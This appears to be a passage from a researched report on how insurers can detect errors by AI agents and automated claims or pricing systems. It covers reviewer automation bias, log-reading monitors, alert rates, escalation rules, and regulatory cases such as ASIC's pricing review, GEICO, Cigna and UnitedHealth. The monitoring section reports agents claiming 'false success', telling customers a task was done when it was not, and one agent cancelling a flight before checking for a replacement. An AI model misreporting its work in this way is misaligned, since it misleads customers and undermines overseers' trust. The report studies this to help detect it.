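It is unclear how much giving reviewers more time would help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about the effect of time pressure, which may depend on the task. But some doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly spent only a few seconds on a denial, which is too little time to check a file. Training does not fully protect reviewers from flawed AI advice. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received flawed ChatGPT advice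 still scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice.

Insurers could also plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes such drills, mainly with health care in mind, but does not test them. A drill would at least measure the share of errors that reviewers miss, which an insurer needs to know before it relies on the reviewers.

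Some experiments probably overstate automation bias among professionals. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic work from their own field. The mammography study is an exception, although its radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers.

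### Monitors that read the agent's log

Other monitoring programs read the log of every action an agent takes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether such programs can detect "false success", in which an agent tells the customer it has done something, such as adding a new car to the policy, but the database shows that it hasn't.

The data came from 9,876 simulated conversations with airline, retail and telecoms customers from a later version of the τ-bench tests. Agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of them, and 616 of these failures were false successes. False successes made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3 per cent in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

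Advani first asked five language models to judge the conversations and measured their performance by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. No model scored above 0.65 with any of five sets of instructions, even when given the full task requirements. The models tended to accept a conversation as successful when the agent ended it confidently. A much simpler program, trained on labelled examples to recognise words and phrases that accompany false success, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen before.

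Advani also reports that the simple program caught 72 per cent of false successes when it flagged a tenth of the conversations, while the best judge caught 13 per cent. That comparison is unfair to the judge. Nearly half the conversations in the judge's test set were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of them could have caught only about 21 per cent. The simple program also scored higher on AUROC, which does not have this problem.

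That program's score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field brought a similar program's score back to about 0.8. So before using such a program, an insurer would have to find some of its own agent's false successes to train it on, probably through an audit.

*TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggled to recognise faulty agent runs and that a small model trained for the task did better. The small model can also stop an agent before its next step, so it might prevent a wrong payment instead of only reporting it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) explains that omissions are especially hard to detect because a log with a missing step still contains ordinary text and actions.

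Model judges do better when they have clear criteria. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) tested a customer-service agent for a regulated industry and found that automated ratings agreed with human ones 76 to 92 per cent of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60 per cent on empathy and frustration. A monitor like Alibaba's sentiment program may therefore be less reliable than one that checks whether the agent verified the caller's identity. Where a judge is still useful, the insurer can measure its bias on a sample checked by humans and correct for it, as described earlier.

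An ordinary check of the policy record before the call ends would catch false successes better than any of these monitors. But the burst-pipe fault would pass this check, because the agent denies the claim, tells the customer so and records the denial correctly. Only a monitor that can interpret the policy would have a chance of finding it.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If p is the share of decisions that are wrong, s the share of wrong decisions that the monitor flags, and f the share of right decisions that it flags by mistake, then:

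share of alerts that are correct = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

False successes made up about 7 per cent of the conversations on which Advani tested the simple program. At an insurer that makes 2,000 decisions a day and gets 20 of them wrong, the share of wrong decisions, p, is only 1 per cent. The table shows what would happen at that insurer if a monitor detected wrong claim decisions as accurately as Advani's program detected false successes.

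| Share flagged in the test | Errors caught | False alerts in the test | Insurer's correct alerts a day | Insurer's false alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 28% | 10 | 30 |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 14 | 105 |
| 20% | 89% | 69% | 18 | 290 |

At the middle setting, half the alerts in the test were false, but at the insurer 88 per cent would be. If each alert took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 20 hours of work a day, most of it spent on decisions that were right. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss alerts without looking properly, a problem known as alert fatigue.

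There is little direct evidence on how claims staff respond to such alerts. Alibaba's workers made less effort after sentiment alerts, but Wang and colleagues think this was because the chats seemed hopeless, not because of false alarms. The benefits caseworkers spent less time on each question as the test went on, with or without a chatbot, and 37 per cent failed a demanding attention check. The test had only 45 questions, while an insurer's reviewers would face more than twice as many alerts every day.

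A stricter setting reduces the workload but misses half the errors. A better approach is for reviewers to check the most suspicious cases individually while a control chart tracks the number of alerts for each type of claim. After the faulty update, alerts on burst-pipe claims would rise from about 6 to 45 a day at the middle setting. Someone watching the chart could see the problem on the first day, even if every reviewer had stopped taking single alerts seriously. This works only if the monitor doesn't misread the exclusion the same way the agent does.

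### Does the agent know when to hand over?

An agent could reduce the need for monitors by passing difficult cases to a person itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a simple rule for when it should. If an unnecessary or necessary review costs the same amount, c, and a wrong decision costs w, the agent should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below:

1 − c/w

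If a review costs $10 and a wrong denial costs $500, the threshold is 98 per cent. The rule assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly. If the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes, a review is worth less, so the best threshold would be somewhat lower.

The agent also needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on past human decisions, including loan approvals and hotel cancellations. The models' behaviour implied an expected accuracy of between 76 and 97 per cent on average, but their actual accuracy averaged between 75 and 80 per cent. GPT-5-mini's estimate was nearly correct overall, but it was up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 too high on toxic comments.

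The models also differed widely in how accurate they had to be before they would act. GPT-5-mini acted in about half of cases when its accuracy was 53 per cent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano needed an accuracy of 91 per cent to act as often. An insurer that switches models could therefore change how many claims reach a person without altering any of its rules. The share of claims handed to a person is easy to measure, and a sudden change in it is a reason to investigate.

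Instructions helped when the model could also reason for longer. GPT-5-mini's decisions about whether to hand a case over for review were right 65 per cent of the time at first. This rose to 87 per cent when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told it that an error cost four times as much as a review and let it reason for longer. Training a smaller model to calculate the costs raised its score to almost 100 per cent, but its prompt included the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without that figure, which an insurer rarely has for a single claim, the trained model's score fell to about 84 per cent.

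Other tests measure whether agents stop when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The tasks in each pair differ by a single detail, such as a missing fact or a conflicting record, and the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask a question in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of pairs right, and 13 models got fewer than half. Models that were good at completing tasks were not reliably good at stopping when they should. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so current scores may be higher.

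Some agents noticed a problem only after they had acted. One cancelled a customer's flight, then discovered that no suitable replacement existed. An insurance agent could make the same mistake by cancelling an old policy before the new one was in force. Liu and colleagues would count this as a failure even if the agent later apologised, because the customer has already lost the cover. An insurer can prevent this particular mistake with a fixed rule in the policy software that blocks cancellation of the old policy until the new one is in force.

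Sending more cases to reviewers lowers the error rate among the remaining cases only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose that after the faulty update the insurer sends the 200 least confident of its 2,000 daily decisions to reviewers, who correct every error they see. If those 200 include half of the 79 wrong decisions, the error rate among the other 1,800 falls to about 2 per cent. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, reviewers see only about eight wrong decisions, and the rate stays near 4 per cent. They could see even fewer if the agent consistently misreads an exclusion, because it may be fully confident in those decisions.

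### Single errors and patterns

A human reviewer is most likely to catch a single error when the file contradicts the recommendation and checking takes less time than deciding from scratch. A reviewer can easily spot a $1,000 deductible on the screen next to a policy that sets it at $500, but a plausible misreading of "gradual leakage" is much harder to catch because the reviewer has to interpret the clause independently. The review also has to happen before the payment or denial goes out.

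A reviewer who does all this well may still miss the pattern. Suppose the insurer has 40 reviewers who each check 50 recommendations a day and catch half of the agent's mistakes. Before the update, each reviewer corrects about one recommendation every four days. Afterwards, each corrects about one a day, and the other 49 still seem fine. Their corrections roughly halve the number of customers affected, but no reviewer sees more than a few bad burst-pipe decisions in a week. Each may reasonably regard them as isolated mistakes, especially if reviewers are as poor as the caseworkers at judging a system's overall quality.

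The combined records are much clearer, with corrections to burst-pipe claims rising from one every two days to 30 a day. As with audit samples, someone has to count the corrections by claim type, and that person also needs the authority to stop the agent.

Even these records omit every mistake that the reviewers accepted. If all 40 reviewers see the same persuasive misreading, their errors are no longer independent, and the number of corrections may barely rise. Auditing a sample of claims can still reveal the fault if different reviewers decide those claims again without seeing the agent's recommendations.

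## Cases of insurers' software errors that ran for months or years

The best public evidence on how long insurers take to notice errors that nobody planted comes from ordinary pricing software. Most of the experiments don't measure this, because researchers already knew which answers were wrong. None of the regulators' accounts below describes an AI agent, and the programs mostly applied fixed rules and tables.

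Much of this experience carries over to agents, because most of the cases involve silent, common-cause errors. But an insurer can rerun a fixed rule on old policies to work out what each customer should have paid, since the rule gives the same answer every time. An agent may answer differently on a second run, and no formula gives the right decision on a disputed leak claim.

Nearly all these cases concern premiums, where a customer may lose a hundred dollars or so without noticing. A wrongly denied burst-pipe claim can cost a household thousands, and some households would dispute it. An AI agent's errors in claims might therefore be discovered sooner than these errors were, but its errors in quotes and renewals probably would not be.

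### Missing discounts in Australia

In the largest case, 11 insurers with 68 per cent of Australia's general insurance market failed to deliver in full the discounts, gift cards and other price benefits they had promised. They owed more than 5.6 million customers an estimated A$815 million, including interest, on more than 6.5 million policies, or about A$125 a policy. Three groups, IAG, RACQ and QBE, accounted for 93 per cent of the money. These figures come from *When the price is not right* (2023), a report by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates the conduct of financial firms.

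Price floors, which stop a premium from falling below a set level, accounted for at least A$379 million, almost half of the total. ASIC gives a simplified example with a premium of A$100, a promised discount of 10 per cent and a floor of A$95. If the software applies the floor first and then the discount, the customer pays A$90. If it applies the discount first, the floor raises the price back to A$95 and the customer loses half the discount. Six of the 11 insurers found that floors had reduced discounts, sometimes because the discount was applied before the floor and sometimes because they had not told customers that a floor could limit the discount.

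ASIC (2021) alleged that Insurance Australia Limited (IAL), a subsidiary of IAG, raised the premium before applying discounts so that the final price stayed above a certain level. For example, for a customer to pay A$95 after a 10 per cent discount, the starting premium would have to be A$105.56. This would be especially hard to detect, because a customer who checked the arithmetic on the bill would find a full 10 per cent discount.

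The software often worked as designed, but another department had promised customers something else. Some insurers had no central list of their promises. Some policy documents offered discounts the insurer never meant to give, and staff updated those documents several times over many years without noticing the mistake. An AI agent could fail the same way if marketing announced a new benefit and nobody updated the agent's prompt.

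Other failures were closer to ordinary bugs. One insurer's system sometimes applied the wrong no-claims discount, a price reduction for customers who have not made claims, if the record of who was at fault in an accident changed shortly before renewal. Staff corrected the discount by hand when a customer asked about it, but customers who didn't ask kept paying the wrong price. ASIC notes that such problems were not uncommon. Reviewers who each correct one burst-pipe denial and move on would likewise leave the underlying error in place.

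### How the insurers found the failures

In October 2021 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) asked all general insurers to check their pricing, then wrote to 11 of them and required them to review the previous five years. The 11 insurers tested 2,000 pricing promises on more than 500 products and examined over 300,000 documents and 30,000 calls. Some also built pricing emulators, programs that recalculate old premiums so that staff can compare them with what customers paid.

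Insurers sometimes discovered large errors through small clues. During one call-centre conversation, an insurer noticed that its system was not applying some discount codes to home policies. It investigated and found a problem that had cost customers an estimated A$3.4 million.

Customers could not easily find such errors because they could see the price but not which discounts the software had applied. Eight of the 11 insurers found that their own employees or associates had probably missed out on discounts. Since these people did not catch the mistake on their own policies, insurers can hardly count on the public to do so.

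ASIC also measured how long the 11 insurers took to detect pricing failures. It had dates for 423 suspected failures that they reported between October 2021 and April 2023, and the median delay was 52 days. About a third took more than 90 days to identify, 15 per cent took a year or more, and 35 failures had lasted over five years. The insurers found only 12 failures within a week. Some failures they reported between 2018 and October 2021 had run for more than ten years.

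The 90-day delay in the burst-pipe example is therefore realistic for pricing software, though longer than the median. The median is a poor measure of how many people were harmed, because it counts every failure equally. At the same daily rate, an error that lasts five years produces about 35 times as many wrong bills as one that lasts 52 days. Another 181 reports lacked a start date or a detection date. These may include some of the oldest failures, since old records are the hardest to reconstruct.

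### Why three warnings were not enough

ASIC had raised the problem publicly well before 2021. In 2013 it announced that the insurer Suncorp was improving its compliance systems after failing to give promised discounts to some customers, including people with several policies. In 2015 it published a review of no-claims discounts in motor insurance, which found that many insurers applied minimum premiums that could reduce the discount. ASIC's chairman reminded the industry of the problem in a 2017 speech.

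This had little effect at IAL, whose price floor operated from 16 March 2014 to 25 September 2019, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited* (2023). IAL's fault was less than a year old when the 2015 review described a closely related one, and it continued for another four and a half years.

In ASIC's *General insurers to repay consumers $815 million for broken pricing promises* (2023), deputy chair Karen Chester blamed the failures on needless complexity, too little spending on systems and data, and inaction by insurers that had known of the risk for years. According to the longer report, when one insurer announced large refunds, others did not check whether they had the same fault. The report also describes a small number of cases in which an insurer recognised that a failure was probably occurring and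 did little or nothing about it.

The 2021 demand was harder to ignore than a general warning. Each of the 11 insurers had to put a senior executive in charge of the review, and that executive had to confirm in writing that it was complete. A general warning leaves each company to decide whether it has the problem, which a company cannot easily tell without a list of its promises.

ASIC's account may still overstate the effect of its intervention. The A$815 million includes failures that insurers had reported since January 2018, almost four years before the demand. IAL's price floor had ended two years before the demand, and IAG's *ASIC civil penalty Federal Court judgment* describes that failure as "self-identified". It is unclear how much would have stayed hidden without the reviews.

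### What the courts have done since

The Federal Court fined IAL A$40 million in June 2023 for misleading more than 600,000 customers. ASIC's *IAL penalised $40 million over pricing discount failures* (2023) calls this the largest penalty against an insurer under the consumer protection laws involved. In November 2023 the court fined RACQ A$10 million. ASIC's *RACQ to pay $10 million for pricing discount failures* (2023) reports that about 459,000 RACQ customers missed out on A$86 million in discounts, and that the company sent misleading policy documents at least five million times between March 2017 and March 2022. RACQ reported the problem itself after reviewing its pricing promises, according to InfoChoice's *RACQ to issue refunds after overcharging customers*.

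The court had also fined the bank Westpac A$15 million after its insurance business sold duplicate policies for the same property to more than 7,000 customers. ASIC reports that the court found Westpac lacked adequate procedures for preventing or detecting duplicates. A simple search for matching names and addresses might have caught the error.

ASIC sued IAL and a sister company over loyalty discounts on home insurance, alleging that they may have raised loyal customers' premiums before applying the discounts (ASIC, 2023). The two companies renewed over a million of the policies between 2017 and 2022. ASIC (2026) listed that case as ongoing. ASIC also sued QBE over discounts offered in more than 500,000 renewal notices (ASIC, 2024), and in 2026 it sued Auto & General over discount claims in its Budget Direct advertisements.

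In a second case against RACQ, from September 2025, ASIC alleges that the insurer sent misleading price comparisons in half a million renewal documents and continued for more than five years despite complaints from customers.

### Two GEICO errors in Texas

GEICO, one of the largest US car insurers, has had two pricing errors in Texas that the state documented unusually well. The first involved zero-dollar claims, on which the insurer pays nothing. A driver might report a dent and learn that the repair costs less than the deductible. Texas law forbids insurers to raise a car premium solely because of such a claim, but GEICO had done so on some policies.

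GEICO discovered the error in August 2024, changed its rating to prevent further overcharges, and told the regulator in January 2025. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Official Order of the Texas Commissioner of Insurance* (2025) cites GEICO's totals of more than 80,000 affected policies and more than $18 million in restitution, including interest. That averages about $225 a policy. The order imposes no fine.

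The order gives no date for the start of the error. It requires GEICO to search all policies that took effect between 1 September 2021 and 19 September 2024, so the error may have lasted about three years. It could also have begun before the search period or partway through it. If the error affected policies at a steady rate over the whole period, the rate was about 72 a day. At that rate, stopping the error after 90 days would have limited the total to about 6,500 policies.

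The second error was in GEICO's vehicle symbols, codes that reflect the type of car and affect its premium. GEICO filed tables with the state that link vehicle identification numbers to these symbols, and some entries were wrong. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Official Order of the Texas Commissioner of Insurance* (2026) reports that the department's staff discovered the errors in June 2025. GEICO submitted corrected filings in September, but the problem affected policies processed from 8 February 2024 until 18 November 2025.

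More than 13,000 policyholders had the wrong symbol, and some paid too much while others paid too little. These errors partly cancel out in total premium income, so a manager who watched only that total could easily have missed them. The eight GEICO companies involved must refund the overcharges with 5 per cent interest by 30 November 2026 and pay a $30,000 penalty. The order does not include the total amount of the refunds.

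GEICO told the department that the error affected less than 1.1 per cent of its active policyholders. At that rate, a random sample of 109 files, as in the NAIC handbook, would have about a 30 per cent chance of containing no affected customers. The staff found the fault in the filed tables, which were the source of all the wrong premiums. Insurers can check an agent's prompt and reference data in the same way, although reading them would not show how a new language model interprets an exclusion.

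### An older case and one without a published cause

A computer error at GEICO overcharged 7 per cent of its customers in Washington State between 24 August 2009 and June 2011, according to Insurance Journal (2011), and GEICO reported it to the regulator on 26 May 2011. *Geico Ordered to Refund $7.5M to Washington Customers* (Cornejo, 2011) gives the number of customers as 25,267. GEICO agreed to a two-year compliance plan with several audits.

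New Jersey's action against GEICO is harder to interpret. Insurance Journal's *GEICO Returns $10.5 Million to New Jersey Policyholders* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the state ordered the company to return more than $10.5 million in premiums and pay a $1.2 million penalty. The order followed a market conduct examination (a regulator's review of how an insurer treats its customers) that was prompted by complaints and covered June 2023 to May 2024. PhillyVoice's *New Jersey orders Geico to pay $10.5 million in refunds for overcharging* (2026) adds that the investigation began two years before the order.

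New Jersey examiners found a "systemic pattern of improper practices" at GEICO that affected more than 15,000 policyholders. The company had charged more than its approved rates, cancelled policies for improper reasons, left required wording out of notices, and failed to tell some owners of written-off cars about their rights. The case is useful evidence that complaints can start a successful investigation. It is weak evidence about software errors, because the public accounts do not establish whether the cause was software, staff or company policy. GEICO also reached an agreement with the Pennsylvania Attorney General that dealt with confusing requests for documents before cancellation (*AG Sunday and GEICO Agree on Improvements to Remedy Customer Confusion*).

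### The cases side by side

The amounts are refunds or missed discounts, and penalties appear under remedy. The IAL and RACQ cases overlap with the Australian total in the first row.

| Case | Start | Detection | Who detected it | Customers | Money | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Australian insurers | Varied; some ran over 10 years | Reported from 2018, many after October 2021 | Insurers, many under pressure from ASIC | Over 5.6 million | A$815 million | Refunds, changes to systems |
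| IAL price floor | March 2014 | By October 2021 | Insurer | Over 600,000 | No separate figure | Refunds, A$40 million penalty |
| RACQ discounts | March 2017 | During a pricing review | Insurer | About 459,000 | A$86 million | Refunds, A$10 million penalty |
| GEICO, Washington | August 2009 | By May 2011 | Insurer | 25,267 | $7.5 million | Refunds, audits |
| GEICO, Texas: zero-dollar claims | Not stated; search begins September 2021 | August 2024 | Insurer | Over 80,000 policies | Over $18 million | Refunds with interest |
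| GEICO, Texas: vehicle symbols | February 2024 | June 2025 | Regulator's staff | Over 13,000 | Not stated | Refunds with interest, $30,000 penalty |
| GEICO, New Jersey (cause not stated) | Not stated | During an examination begun about 2024 | Regulator, after complaints | Over 15,000 | Over $10.5 million | Refunds, $1.2 million penalty |

Insurers, who hold the data, found most of these errors themselves. But an error can be called "self-reported" whether or not the insurer was required to look for it. GEICO reported the zero-dollar error voluntarily, while many of the Australian insurers were searching because their regulator had required it.

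### The wait after detection

Errors can continue after they are discovered. The vehicle-symbol error ran for about 16 months before the Texas staff found it and for another five months afterwards. If the wrongly rated policies were spread evenly over the period, about a quarter of them came after the discovery. GEICO stopped the zero-dollar error faster. The last policies in the search took effect three to seven weeks after the discovery, depending on when in August the error was discovered.

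GEICO told Texas about the zero-dollar claims four to six months after discovering the error. A late report makes affected customers wait longer for their money and delays any warning to other insurers that might have the same fault, though it doesn't increase the number of customers affected if the error has already stopped.

Repayment can take as long as detection. In the vehicle-symbol case, the refund deadline is 17 months after discovery, slightly longer than the error went unnoticed. A driver who overpaid in February 2024 could wait 33 months, until November 2026. For the zero-dollar claims, the deadline was 1 April 2025, seven or eight months after discovery, so the earliest affected customers waited mostly because detection was slow.

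Part of the delay comes from the look-back review, in which the insurer searches past cases to find and compensate everyone affected. Missing records can make this very slow. One Australian insurer tried to recalculate a sample of old home premiums and could match what customers had paid in only 60 per cent of cases. Another had made 13.5 million manual price changes, about 12.5 million of them with no recorded reason. The pricing in these cases used fixed formulas, and an AI agent's decisions would be much harder to reconstruct without complete logs.

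Refunds also leave some of the harm uncompensated. The Texas orders cover people who held a policy, so a driver who saw an inflated quote and bought elsewhere gets nothing. Some policyholders will have moved, and if GEICO cannot deliver a cheque or the customer never cashes it, the money goes to the state comptroller as unclaimed property. Interest of 5 per cent on a $225 overcharge comes to about $34 over three years, which is fair payment for the delay but little help to someone who dropped part of their cover because the premium was too high.

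### The errors missing from the record

These cases include only errors that somebody eventually found, so they are a poor guide to how often mass errors happen or how long they typically last. Estimates based on them could be too high or too low.

Published cases probably overstate how long errors typically last. An insurer that catches a small error within two days may correct it without a public order. Long errors also have more time to be discovered by chance. Suppose an insurer has 100 errors a year that last a month each and one a year that lasts five years. On any given day, about eight short errors and five long ones are in progress. An examiner who found every error in progress that day would conclude that almost 40 per cent of errors last five years, when the true share is about 1 per cent. The Australian reviews looked back over five years, which reduces this effect.

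The longest errors may still be running undetected. The 11 Australian insurers used samples for many of their checks and had little data from some older systems. ASIC's figures also exclude companies with the remaining 32 per cent of the market. And because ASIC was looking for broken price promises, its figures provide little information about wrongly denied claims or customers whom a call-centre worker talked out of filing.

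GEICO's repeated appearance is weak evidence that it makes more mistakes than its competitors. GEICO is very large and reported two of the four errors itself, and Texas publishes its orders in detail. An insurer that never looks for errors would have a cleaner public record. Regulators also have more reason to pursue overcharges than undercharges, so errors in the customer's favour are probably the least visible.

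## Cases in which algorithms decided coverage or claims

The pricing errors in Australia and Texas mostly cost customers modest sums that insurers could repay. A wrong coverage decision can cause harm that a refund can't undo, such as leaving a driver uninsured or sending a patient home too early. The systems in the following cases range from an underwriting tool with AI features to software that applied fixed rules. Nothing published suggests that any of them was an AI agent. The courts have not yet decided the two largest disputes.

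### A cancelled car policy in Philadelphia

In May 2026 Pennsylvania's attorney general announced an agreement with GEICO after an investigation that began with one complaint. A woman in West Philadelphia had bought a car insurance policy. GEICO routinely puts new customers through a 60-day review, and a tool with AI features selected her for further checks. GEICO asked her for documents and warned that it might cancel the policy if she did not send them. She believed she had sent what it asked for. According to the attorney general, GEICO did not tell her otherwise before it cancelled the policy, and she drove uninsured without knowing it.

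In the public accounts, the AI tool's only task was to choose her for review. The accounts do not say whether a person or a program judged her documents. Most of the chances to prevent the harm came after the tool had chosen her.

An employee could have reviewed the customer's selection before GEICO wrote to her. Selecting her may not have been a mistake, but it started a process that could end in cancellation. An insurer can check whether its tool selects customers from some neighbourhoods more often than others. The attorney general's civil rights section led this investigation, and the state was concerned that the process would confuse lower-income customers.

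The request for documents was another chance to detect the error. GEICO required two proofs of residency, which a genuine resident may not have to hand. If many customers fail such a test and later turn out to live where they said, the test is too strict. GEICO now accepts one proof, such as a driving licence showing the address on the policy.

The easiest time to check was when her documents arrived. A file needs a status between "complete" and "nothing received", and a message that tells the customer what is missing. Clark Hill's *Pennsylvania AG Settles with GEICO over Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, recommends confirming such deficiencies and giving customers reasonable time to correct them.

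A fixed rule could then have blocked the cancellation, because she had sent something and GEICO had not told her it was inadequate. An employee could have phoned her instead. Even after the cancellation, a call to confirm she knew about it would have shortened the time she drove without insurance.

GEICO agreed to give customers the tool selects an extra week, to train its staff, and to follow the state's guidance on AI. Clark Hill explains that the guidance makes insurers responsible for both their own tools and those they buy from vendors. Insurance Journal reported that GEICO admitted no violation. The specific changes cover deadlines, documents and training, not how the tool selects people.

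An ordinary audit sample could have missed this problem. A reviewer who compared her documents with GEICO's rules might have agreed that they were inadequate and marked the cancellation as correct. The reviewer would have found the error only by also checking whether she knew the documents were inadequate.

The number of customers affected is not public. GEICO is the third-largest car insurer in the state, so the same process could have affected many people, but one complaint is too little evidence to estimate how many. If each affected customer had a 1 per cent chance of complaining to the state, a single complaint would be consistent with about 3 to 560 affected customers. The attorney general's announcement mentions no look-back review to find the others.

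### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compares the code for a treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis and flags claims where the two do not match. A 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors approved the resulting denials in large batches without reading patients' files (Daniel Schwarcz, *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, 2026). The doctors reportedly denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (NFP, *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, 2025).

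Together, those reviews would have taken about 100 hours. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 30 doctors for the same two months. If the reported figures are right, Cigna did not give doctors enough time to read the files.

That doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Schwarcz points out that a patient's circumstances can justify an unusual treatment, so a mismatch between codes does not prove the treatment was unnecessary. Some of the treatments may still have fallen outside the patients' plans, and nobody has published an independent check of the 300,000 decisions. The clearer danger is a common-cause error. If the software lacked one legitimate pairing of diagnosis and treatment, it would flag every patient with that pairing, and a doctor who approved the batch would have no reason to notice.

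Cigna said publicly in 2023 that PxDx was simple sorting technology rather than AI, and that it did not deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still be billed for that treatment. In its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Cigna argued that the plaintiffs had not shown any breach of their plans, and that PxDx had not denied the claims of two of them.

The judge accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Before customers can dispute whether a denial was right, they may therefore need to find out which system produced it. That requires the insurer's records, which customers usually see only after suing.

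The same ruling, from the end of March 2025, let the lawsuit continue in part. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that none of the six named plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits, though the judge allowed them to try again. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that the case is suitable for a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, because Cigna applied one common process to everyone.

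By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides then proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by 29 October and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. Under the existing schedule, the California trial is set for 30 November 2027. The stipulation also mentions a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut.

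### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Unlike PxDx, nH Predict makes a forecast about each patient. It is used for people who leave hospital for a nursing facility and belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth, the tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients. Its maker, naviHealth, began managing such care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020.

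The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth turned these estimates into limits by setting targets to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length and disciplining or dismissing employees who departed from the predictions. On a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours, though such a target could apply to the average stay rather than to each patient.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticises the insurance industry.

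UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as an aid to planning a patient's discharge, for example by arranging help at home in time. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. Only doctors, of whom naviHealth has about 122, can deny care, and the company says they do so without relying on the tool.

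According to the same document, coordinators use the tool to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs to stay, but they make the final choice of date. So even by UnitedHealth's account, a prediction that was too short could lead to an earlier review, and therefore an earlier opportunity to stop paying. If the tool underestimated recovery times for one type of injury, it could lead to earlier reviews for every patient with that injury. The lawsuit has not yet established whether the tool changed any decisions.

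In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The rest of the case is mainly a contract dispute about whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents about nH Predict, including those of its internal AI Review Board, but not the tool's source code or underlying data. The order does not resolve whether the tool decided coverage.

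That order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth's staff and procedures came with its software, so the increase cannot be attributed to the tool alone. Some of the additional denials may also have been correct.

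According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than eight years after naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth. A lawsuit may eventually compensate patients, but it is too slow to limit the number affected.

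### Why a 90 per cent reversal rate is not an error rate

The most widely repeated claim about nH Predict is that it has a 90 per cent error rate. The complaint bases this figure on its allegation that more than 90 per cent of denials are reversed through internal appeals or hearings before federal judges. Only challenged denials can be reversed this way, so the figure does not directly measure the error rate among unchallenged denials.

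Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, and r the share of those appeals that succeed. If every successful appeal reveals a wrong denial and every failed appeal a right one, the error rate among all denials, e, must lie within these limits:

ar ≤ e ≤ ar + (1 − a)

The complaint puts the appeal rate at roughly 0.2 per cent. With a reversal rate of 90 per cent, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if every unchallenged denial was right, to 99.98 per cent, if every one was wrong.

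Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, of which 1,000 are wrong. Eighteen of the wrongly denied patients appeal and win, while two of the 9,000 correctly denied patients appeal and lose. The appeal rate is then 0.2 per cent and the reversal rate 90 per cent, as in the complaint, but the error rate is 10 per cent. This could easily happen, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal and may find it easier to get a doctor's support.

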